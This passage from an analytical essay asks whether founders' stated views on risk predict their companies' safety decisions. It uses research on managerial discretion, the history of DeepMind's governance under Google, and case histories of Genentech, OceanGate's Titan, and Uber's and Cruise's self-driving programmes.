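If this is right, founders' beliefs should predict decisions only where founders are free to act on them. *The Impact of Managerial Discretion on Firm Performance* similarly predicts that in multinational companies, leadership should be associated with performance where managers have wide discretion and have little effect where they don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that founders who fear their product would delay 80% of risky launches if the choice were theirs, and founders who don't fear it would delay 20%. When investors or directors decide instead, the company delays 40% of launches whatever the founder thinks. If founders decide a share *d* of launches, the difference between the two groups is

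gap in delay rates = d × (80% − 20%)

| Share of launches the founder decides | Delays with a worried founder | Delays with an unworried founder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 10% | 44% | 38% | 6 points |

In the bottom row, someone who had read everything the founders wrote would forecast barely better than someone who knew only the base rate. As the founder's share of decisions rises from 10% to 50%, companies with worried founders delay more launches and those with unworried founders delay fewer, so more founder discretion doesn't make companies safer in general.

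Some of the research on executives' values fits the prediction. Chief executives' politics predicted their companies' conduct better when the executives had more power, and so did their experience of disasters in childhood, though neither study was specifically about founders.

### Votes, money, rivals and staff

A founder with most of the votes can choose the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Raising money usually shrinks that majority. A sole founder who sells 20% of the company in each of three funding rounds still owns 51% of it, but a fourth such round reduces the stake to 41%. Investors may also demand board seats or vetoes long before the founder loses the majority.

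Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. Fewer than a quarter led their companies' initial public offerings. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) examined whether founders of 6,130 start-ups kept the chief executive's job and control of the board. Each kind of control they kept was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Giving up control may have helped companies grow, but investors may also have insisted on it mainly at the most promising ones.

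Founders of companies that need a lot of money will often have less power than founders of companies that need little. This makes the conduct of frontier AI developers harder to forecast from their founders' stated views, because training their models is so expensive. A founder may write an essay about danger while owning the whole company, then face the decision it describes years later, when several large investors sit on the board.

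Rivals can restrict even a founder who holds every vote. If customers switch to a competitor whenever a launch is late, the founder can still order a delay, but the company may not be able to bear the lost revenue from many of them. A law that makes every company run the same safety test can relieve that pressure, because a careful founder can run the test without falling behind. It also removes a careless founder's option to skip the test.

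Founders also depend on employees who can leave. Engineers who object to a project can refuse to work on it, and those who want to move faster can join a rival. A founder who hires mainly from companies that release products quickly may also find later that few managers support a delay.

### Powerful executives, investors and injuries

In *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021), Haga and co-authors tested whether powerful chief executives run safer workplaces, using 31,924 annual observations of individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Employees had fewer injuries and illnesses, and took fewer days away from work, at companies whose chief executives had more structural power. This power comes from formal position, such as also chairing the board. Employees also had fewer injuries where chief executives had power based on expertise.

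But injuries were higher at companies controlled by chief executives whose power came from ownership. This result is the most relevant to founders, since many own large stakes. One possible reason is that owners pay for more of the precautions themselves. A founder with 30% of a company effectively pays $3 million of a $10 million safety program, while a hired executive with 0.1% pays $10,000. The founder would also effectively pay 30% of any fines after an accident, but the worker would suffer the injury. The injury result is consistent with the earlier finding that chief executives with larger stakes were slower to recall medical devices.

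Haga and co-authors suggest that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates, and that powerful ones are better at persuading employees to take safety seriously. The study did not measure the executives' beliefs, so it can't show that power let them act on their values. It also suggests that the source of a leader's power matters as well as the amount.

Outside investors are not reliably better for safety. In *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety*, Shi, Xia and Meyer-Doyle (2022) found that injuries and illnesses increased at companies targeted by activist institutional investors, such as funds that buy shares and then push for changes. The increase was larger when the activists were not politically liberal, and also when the company's board was not. Activists choose their targets, so injuries might have risen at some of these companies anyway. Still, the result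 about boards suggests that directors can soften the pressure, so how much a founder can spend on safety may depend partly on what the directors value.

Selling shares on a stock market exposes a company to many more investors. Guiso and colleagues found that listed companies were less able to sustain integrity as a value, and that traditional measures of corporate governance made little difference. Managers who have to report profits every quarter may be more tempted to break a promise that would pay off only years later. Companies that list may also differ from those that stay private in other ways that affect integrity, so the comparison does not prove that listing weakens it.

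Despite these findings, leaving a founder in charge can be risky, because a powerful founder can remove checks on a bad belief. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, said that better access to tests would help people detect disease early. She held almost all of the company's votes, so its directors, who included two former US secretaries of state, could not have outvoted her. The company gave patients unreliable results and later voided two years of tests from its own machines. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. A board able to dismiss her might not have noticed the problem sooner, but it could have acted once others noticed it.

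Giving a board more control also has drawbacks. Ponomareva et al. (2019) argue that strategic control by a board helps limit managers' opportunism but can stop a company from making full use of managers' expertise. They were concerned with shareholders' wealth, but the equivalent for safety would be a board that stops a reckless founder from launching a product and also overrules a founder who understands a technical danger better than the directors do.

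### Legal forms meant to protect a belief

Some founders try to write their beliefs into the company's legal structure so that later owners or managers can't easily abandon them. Several of the available structures do more to protect the founder's control of the company than to protect those beliefs.

*Dual-class shares* give some shareholders more votes per share than others. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder keeps a majority with just over 9% of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin adopted this arrangement when Google went public in 2004, and it has let them keep most of the votes long after selling most of the company. Other shareholders therefore can't force a policy on them, but the founders can still change their minds or leave the decision to managers.

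An *ethics board* has only the powers that a company's rules or a contract give it. Most can only advise. Google appointed an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. A contract could give a board a veto that a court would enforce, but someone with the right to sue would have to bring the case, and the parties could agree to rewrite the contract.

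Under *non-profit control*, a charity appoints the company's directors. The charity's board must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue the board members if they don't. The board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make investors keep funding the company or employees keep working there. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

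A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less. The law therefore protects directors who choose safety over profit but doesn't require them to do so.

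Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, chose this form for a new company, Discovery Loop, in August 2026. Dean said that working outside a public company would allow decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). But Discovery Loop still depends on a public company, because Google's parent, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will supply computing power that Discovery Loop can't easily do without.

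A *trust* can hold shares or the right to elect directors for a stated purpose, as Anthropic's does. A court can make trustees follow the trust's terms. But the terms may let others change the arrangement, and trustees can stop a dangerous decision only if they learn about it in time and are willing to replace directors over it. Ernst Abbe went further at Zeiss by giving the company to a foundation, so there were no outside shareholders to object to his rules. A founder who needs billions of dollars from investors can't easily do the same.

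### What DeepMind's founders obtained from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the biggest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Hassabis was worried too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, his biographer Sebastian Mallaby says that Elon Musk once told Hassabis people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them.

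These warnings did little to set DeepMind apart from its later competitors. Mallaby says that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. DeepMind was unusual because its founders tried to put their concern into a contract.

DeepMind's founders needed a buyer with money and computing power. The company had no product, and Mallaby says its early backers did not want to keep investing. Musk tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computing power. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million and later spent nearly a billion dollars a year on its research.

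Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation by the magazine *1843*, reported that DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. According to 9to5Google's summary of the investigation, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and would give an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that the terms also ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

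On paper, the agreement was much stronger than an advisory board, but Google now owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract, so DeepMind's managers would have had to enforce it against their employer. Google did not publish the agreement or name the board's members, though 9to5Google mentions a rumor that all three founders were among them. The clause about AGI would take effect only once someone decided that AGI existed. Meanwhile, Google could decide how much computing power DeepMind received.

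DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a legal structure like those non-profits use. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla (2021). The board was supposed to limit Google's control, but Suleyman, who sat on it, also worked for Google by then. DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join the board.

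Competition then limited the founders' choices further. In an interview published in January 2023, Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things with AI. A few weeks later, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bard came from another part of Google, so Hassabis had not simply ignored his own advice. But soon after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby, "this is war". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of catching up.

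### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's best-known restriction on AI came from its employees, not from DeepMind's founders. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles for the company. Google said it would not develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

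The following month, DeepMind and Hassabis signed a public pledge to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge covered much less than the ban on military use that Hassabis had described in 2015. A company could keep the 2018 pledge and still sell planning, intelligence or logistics software to an army.

In February 2025 Google removed the section of its principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance. In a blog post explaining the new version, Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The new principles promised that projects would have human oversight and respect international law, but did not list projects Google would refuse.

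On May 1, 2026, the US Department of War named Google among eight companies covered by agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned over the company's Pentagon contracts. Engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over its military work, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

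Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the Pentagon deal from within the company, has also left. Google had changed its list of AI principles in 2025, but Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted they "haven't changed". Hassabis may have meant that the company still weighed benefits against harms, but an outsider could learn very little from such a general principle about which contracts Google will accept.

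Employees now have less influence than they had in 2018, when a petition and some resignations were enough to end a contract. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership. A union official said management had ignored their concerns, while Google DeepMind said it had listened and acted in good faith.

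### Did the founders' beliefs change, or their power?

DeepMind's founders have lost power in stages. They gave up ownership in 2014 and their bid for autonomy in 2021. Suleyman left Google in 2022. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Nolan describes these changes as formalizing a shift already under way, and notes that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several leading researchers had gone to rivals.

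Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that stepping back from daily operations would let him focus on its broader development, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). He may well have wanted the change, but it means the founder who negotiated for control of AGI no longer runs the day-to-day work on the models most likely to become AGI.

There is little sign that Hassabis stopped worrying about catastrophe. In 2023 he and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In July 2026 he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). By October he was saying that regulation had to be balanced against opportunity (The Irish Times, 2026, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*), a view compatible with fearing catastrophe.

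Hassabis's public position on military work changed. In 2015 he presented the ban on it as an achievement, and ten years later he co-wrote a blog post arguing for a policy without one. He may really have changed his mind, since someone who expected authoritarian states to use AI in war might reasonably conclude that democracies needed it too. But the head of a Google division could hardly publish a post against Google's policy and keep his job, so the post is weak evidence of what he privately thought.

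The order of events suggests that Google's power over DeepMind mattered before any change in Hassabis's views. By May 2024, nine months before he publicly defended the new principles, military organizations could already buy Google's AI through its cloud business. That month about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with those organizations. So before Hassabis changed what he said, the ban he had described in 2015 had either stopped working or never covered sales by the rest of Google. His views may also have moved toward those of the executives around him, as research on the politics of management teams suggests can happen.

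In 2014, Google's ownership of DeepMind was a better predictor of the lab's military work than its founders' warnings were. The founders' views did predict that DeepMind would take AI risk seriously as a research subject, and it has employed safety researchers ever since, but their work rarely required Google to turn down a customer. Refusing to sell the company might not have preserved the founders' discretion either, because DeepMind had no product to fund its research and few other investors were willing to wait for one.

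## Three case histories: gene splicing, a submersible and self-driving cars

DeepMind's founders stated what they would refuse to do, but later lost the power to act on it. Leaders in biotechnology, deep-sea submersibles and self-driving cars had different amounts of power, and some were much more specific than others about the risks they would accept. Historians and official investigators have dated much of what these people said and did, which makes it possible to ask what an outsider could have forecast.

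### Genentech and the 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into bacteria, which copied the genes as they multiplied. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed a method for this with Stanley Cohen of Stanford, and in July 1974 both men signed a public letter about the dangers. The eleven signers, who included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, asked other scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. These were giving bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The signers also warned against inserting ordinary animal DNA lightly, because it often contains sequences also found in tumor viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop.

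In April 1976, Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make medicines by gene splicing. Someone who knew only that Boyer had signed the letter might not have expected this, but the letter didn't ask anyone to stay out of business, and Boyer seems never to have thought he should. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he was already considering making human insulin in bacteria in 1974, the year he signed. That November, while the pause was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on his and Cohen's method.

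A reader who took the letter literally would have predicted only that Boyer would avoid the deferred experiments. That would have been correct, but it would have been correct about anyone else in the field too. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed, even though many scientists had protested against it. Knowing that Boyer had signed therefore didn't improve on the base rate. His signature also couldn't have shown which signers would become entrepreneurs, since Cohen signed the same letter but only advised a biotechnology company, Cetus, and didn't join Genentech.

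The pause ended after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, published guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Containment levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the most dangerous germs. The guidelines bound scientists who received NIH money. Other federal agencies later adopted them, but Congress never passed the bills that would have extended them to private companies.

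Genentech could therefore have ignored the guidelines without breaking a federal law. But its first insulin money paid for work in Boyer's university laboratory, and a breach at UCSF soon showed how disruptive violations could be. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, who worked for Boyer's colleague Howard Goodman, cloned a rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. He had got the plasmid from Boyer's laboratory and thought it was ready to use. Goodman's group discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept studying the clones before eventually destroying them. The university investigated, and *Science* reported the affair. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory around this time thought it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". This is one visitor's impression, but it suggests that Boyer's signature had little influence on the young scientists around him.

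Boyer chose a way of making insulin that avoided most of the restrictions. Scientists already knew the order of the amino acids in insulin, so chemists could work out a DNA sequence that would encode it and build that sequence from scratch. In February 1977 Boyer approached two specialists, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital in southern California. Most amino acids can be encoded by more than one DNA sequence, and the synthetic gene used different sequences from the human gene. It also lacked the sections for parts of the protein that the body later removes.

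Yansura, an early Genentech scientist, recalled that the guidelines counted the result as non-human, and thought this was "in some ways" absurd. So Genentech could clone the gene in an ordinary laboratory, while its rivals Goodman and Harvard's Walter Gilbert needed a P4 facility to work with the natural human gene. *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’* dates Genentech's announcement of its success to September 6, 1978, a few months before the NIH began to relax its rules.

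This workaround was not reckless. The NIH had restricted animal DNA mainly because an unknown fragment might carry a hidden virus or cancer gene, and a gene that chemists had built one unit at a time could not carry either unnoticed. Using a synthetic gene did not address a separate worry, that bacteria making a human hormone might harm someone who swallowed them.

The guidelines also limited batches of gene-spliced bacteria to ten litres. Many companies voluntarily sent their plans to the NIH's advisory committee for approval, but Genentech could leave much of this to its partner, the drug company Eli Lilly, which was going to manufacture the insulin. Young (2006), who supervised the work at Lilly, recalls dealing with the committee. Yansura said ten litres was far more than his laboratory needed, and he believed the limit had been lifted by the time Genentech was making growth hormone.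 Genentech used a P4 facility for its work on a foot-and-mouth vaccine. If one employee's memories from more than twenty years later are accurate, the company followed the rules when it had to and arranged its most important project so that they hardly applied.

Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried. They had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria can't process, so bacteria seemed unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident. In January 1980 the NIH lowered its containment requirements for many experiments with one laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Researchers used that strain in about 80% of gene-splicing studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

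Boyer may have changed his mind about the danger along with everyone else, but that change came too late to explain a decision he made in early 1977. There is also little evidence that he abandoned a belief, since he had agreed to a temporary pause and kept to it. In making insulin, Genentech mainly worked around a rule, apparently to move faster. Riggs said later that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". In 1976, the NIH guidelines would have been a better guide to Genentech's methods than the letter Boyer had signed.

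### OceanGate's case against certification

A classification society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping, checks a vessel's design, materials and construction against detailed standards, and a vessel that passes is called "classed". OceanGate's submersible Titan was never classed, and the company defended this in an unsigned blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). OceanGate argued that approval could take years for a design so new that no standards existed. Its main complaint, quoted in the Washington Examiner, was that keeping outsiders informed about every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". Stockton Rush made the same case under his own name later that year, when he told *Smithsonian* magazine that regulations had made the submersible industry "obscenely safe" and kept it from innovating.

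By then OceanGate had been rejecting advice to certify Titan for at least a year. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, had inspected the vessel and reported serious concerns in January 2018. According to Outside, he wanted tests that could find flaws in the hull without damaging it, and he urged the company to bring in the American Bureau of Shipping. OceanGate dismissed him that month and later sued him for sharing confidential information.

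Two months after the dismissal, members of an industry group, the Marine Technology Society, drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" about OceanGate's experimental approach and warning that the results could be catastrophic (Marine Technology Society, 2018). A committee member shared a draft with OceanGate, and Rush and the committee's chair discussed it and "agreed to disagree", according to the society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023). Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory also stopped working with the company because it would not follow their recommendations on testing and safety, Dockwalk reported.

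The 2019 post came too late to predict OceanGate's earlier decisions, but it predicted the later ones well. After test dives that year, the company found a crack in Titan's hull and replaced the hull. Building a new one was an obvious opportunity to involve a classification society, but OceanGate did not do so. From 2021 it carried paying passengers to the Titanic in a vessel that nobody outside the company had certified.

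According to the industry letter, 40 years of safe operation were partly due to the habit of following shared standards. Given that base rate, a forecaster who knew nothing about Rush should have expected a company taking passengers that deep to seek certification. Knowing what Rush had said would have led the forecaster to predict, correctly, that his company would not seek it.

Rush's statements predicted his decision partly because they were specific. They specified the decision itself, much as the most useful question in the contraception research specified the pill and the next two years. Refusing certification in public also invites criticism from customers and insurers, and a founder who intended to certify the vessel later would have had no reason to refuse publicly.

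Rush also had almost complete discretion. He was OceanGate's chief executive and Titan's designer and pilot, so few people could keep his opinion from becoming the company's decision. He could dismiss employees who objected, and if partners left, there were fewer people who might have slowed him down. No government stopped him either, because the company had not registered Titan with any country and no authority had inspected it.

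Investigators later found the kind of engineering problems that certification might have caught. Deep submersibles typically have a spherical pressure hull, which spreads the load evenly, but Titan's was a carbon-fibre cylinder. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* says OceanGate never confirmed that the finished cylinder was as strong as its design assumed. The company therefore did not know how many dives to the Titanic the hull would survive. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticized the engineering process.

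The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) report covers OceanGate's evasion of US law, its "toxic safety culture", an untested window and the properties of carbon fibre. The investigation's chair, Jason Neubauer, called the deaths preventable. According to Michigan Public, investigators thought Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived.

Rush's published views predicted that he would refuse certification, but they gave far too favorable an impression of the checks OceanGate would run instead. The company advertised its own safety procedures and had fitted Titan with two systems to monitor the hull, one measuring strain and the other detecting sounds of damage. When the monitoring data changed after a dive in 2022, the company did not act on them.

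There is good evidence against his belief. Patrick Lahey, who runs the rival builder Triton Submarines, told a congressional committee that engineers from the classification society DNV had helped rather than stifled the development of a submersible that goes almost three times as deep as the Titanic. By then the vessel had made 18 dives to the bottom of the deepest ocean trenches. Lahey had a commercial interest in praising certification, and his vessel's titanium sphere departed less from existing standards than a carbon-fibre cylinder did, but Triton had still built something new and had it certified.

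None of this proves that Rush skipped certification because of his belief about innovation. Certification would have taken time and money, and a founder short of both might have skipped it even without that belief.

### Uber's test cars and the crash in Tempe

Anthony Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car project, then left and co-founded a self-driving truck company, Otto. Uber bought Otto in 2016 and put him in charge of its own programme. That December, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state testing permit. Levandowski argued publicly that the company didn't need one because a person was monitoring each car. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them.

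Levandowski's more striking remarks on risk became public later or were reported by other people. According to The Verge, he reportedly told Uber engineers, "I'm pissed we didn't have the first death", after a driver died in a crash involving another company's technology. John Krafcik, the chief executive of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, testified in February 2018 that Levandowski had seen no need for backup steering and brakes. Levandowski's best-known line, quoted by KQED, is that for someone whose job is to advance technology "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". It appeared in a *New Yorker* article in October 2018, seven months after the Tempe crash, so nobody could have used it to predict the crash.

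Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, had said more about competition than about danger. In 2016 he said self-driving technology was existential for Uber, because a rival that no longer had to pay drivers could charge less. A reader could reasonably have predicted that Uber would hurry to develop it.

Several years before 2017, Google let employees try cars that drove themselves on highways but needed a person ready to take over. Cameras showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. In October 2017, Waymo's Krafcik said Google had dropped the feature because people who had stopped paying attention couldn't take control quickly enough.

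Uber had been sending two people out in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one operator, which made the cars more dependent on a single person's attention. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber told investigators that this let it run more cars and that a new tablet had made the recording simpler. Other companies kept a second person in the car, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*.

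On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian, and its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, leaving emergencies to the operator. The operator was looking down for much of the approach, and her phone was streaming a television show.

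The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo's technical reason for not running both systems together was that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere. But after the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their radars and left Volvo's emergency braking active while Uber's system was driving.

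The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees and a list of core values, but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It banned operators from using phones, and caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. But managers seldom checked the videos from inside the cars unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that they had ever reviewed this operator's. Uber hardly enforced the phone ban, which made it much like the No Smoking signs that Meyer and Rowan described.

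Uber's conduct closely fits Levandowski's remarks, especially those about backup systems. But he stopped leading the programme in April 2017 (Korosec, 2017, *Uber’s Head of Self-Driving Car Research Steps Aside as Waymo Lawsuit Looms*), and Uber fired him the next month. Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June. Uber removed the second operator after both men had lost their authority, when Dara Khosrowshahi was already in charge. Their attitudes may have persisted at the company, or the remaining managers may simply have wanted more cars on the road. The NTSB's investigation wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

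Levandowski had earlier worked under much stricter limits at Google. Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case* repeats an allegation from the *New Yorker* article that he altered the software there so that cars could use forbidden routes, and that a trip in one of these cars ended in a crash that badly injured another executive. If the allegation is true, his attitude affected conduct at Google, but he had to get around the company's rules to act on it. At Uber he ran the programme and could set many of the rules himself. A forecast based only on Levandowski's opinions would have been the same for both companies.

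### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief executive of the self-driving company Cruise, presented rapid expansion as a way to save lives. In July 2023 Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements that began, "Humans are terrible drivers", and cited the tens of thousands of Americans who die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, more people die with each month of delay. Someone who accepted this argument could care deeply about safety and still expand as fast as possible. Cruise did expand quickly, and by that autumn it was running driverless taxis in several cities.

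On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise self-driving car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more damage than the crash itself. Its staff met regulators the next day, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the staff had not disclosed the dragging, and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Staff had meant to show regulators a video of the crash rather than describe it, but connection problems interfered with the playback. The lawyers found no deliberate plan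 to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Vogt resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to a federal investigation.

Vogt's public argument would have helped predict how quickly Cruise would expand, but not whether it would be candid after an accident. Cruise argued publicly that its cars were safer than human drivers. That claim may even have made honesty harder, because a company that depends on it has a lot to lose from describing how one of its cars dragged an injured woman.

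### Waymo's record and other explanations

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
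| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes the data so that others can check it. The most debatable step is that Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

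Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo's total is tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023, as The Verge reported. This objection is much stronger for deaths than for injuries, because the reliability of the comparison depends on how many crashes one would expect from human drivers over Waymo's distance. One would expect more than 1,000 injury crashes but only about three fatal ones, since American drivers have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles.

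Waymo's data fit what Krafcik said about risk, but they are poor evidence that his statements predicted the company's decisions. They measure how well a product worked in 2026, five years after he left, and compare it with human drivers rather than with Uber or Cruise. Waymo also was not cautious in every respect. In November 2017, weeks after Uber had cut its crews to one person, Waymo announced that it was testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. This was consistent with Krafcik's view that an inattentive human is a poor backup, but a reader who had classified him only as "cautious" would probably not have predicted it.

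Money could explain much of the difference between the companies. Google started its project in 2009 and could fund it indefinitely from advertising profits. Uber started six years later, was losing billions of dollars, and feared that a rival's driverless taxis would destroy its main business. The NTSB's account directly links Uber's removal of the second operator to its wish to run more cars. General Motors spent billions on Cruise, but Cruise still hurried, so a parent company's patience may matter more than its wealth. General Motors had told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

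Regulation explains less of the contrast between Uber and Waymo, because both were testing in Arizona under the same light rules. Weak oversight allowed Uber to operate without a safety plan, but Waymo did better without being required to. Uber also chose Arizona partly because of its leaders' attitudes, since it moved its cars there after refusing to apply for California's permit. That refusal was the only time before the crash that a leader of the programme took a public position on a specific safety rule, and it was a better warning than anything Levandowski said about brakes.

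The Tempe crash also shows how quickly a company can change when the pressure on it changes. Nine months later, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and a separate safety department under an experienced manager. In a simulation, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber probably made these changes because of the death, the suspension in Arizona and the federal investigation. A change of leader can't explain them, because Khosrowshahi was chief executive both before and after the crash.

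### Why three cases cannot give a rate

OceanGate is the only one of the three cases in which a founder's words clearly predicted the decision better than the base rate did. Rush had announced the exact decision and had the power to make it. Boyer also signed a specific statement, but everyone else in his field followed it too. Levandowski's reported attitude matched what Uber did, but he no longer had the power to decide by the time Uber cut its crews. This pattern fits the research on specific attitudes and on discretion. But Rush both made a specific statement and controlled the decision, so his case can't show which mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone.

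The cases also suggest that a founder's objection to a safeguard may predict a company's decisions better than an expression of concern does. Rush rejected certification and Levandowski rejected a permit, and their companies went ahead without them. Boyer's concern about hazards and Vogt's about road deaths were both compatible with moving quickly. One possible reason is that an objection to a safeguard usually refers to a specific decision, while an expression of concern may not. Another is that ignoring a safeguard usually saves money, so the company has a financial interest in doing what the founder already favors. Four people are far too few to establish this, but researchers could test it.

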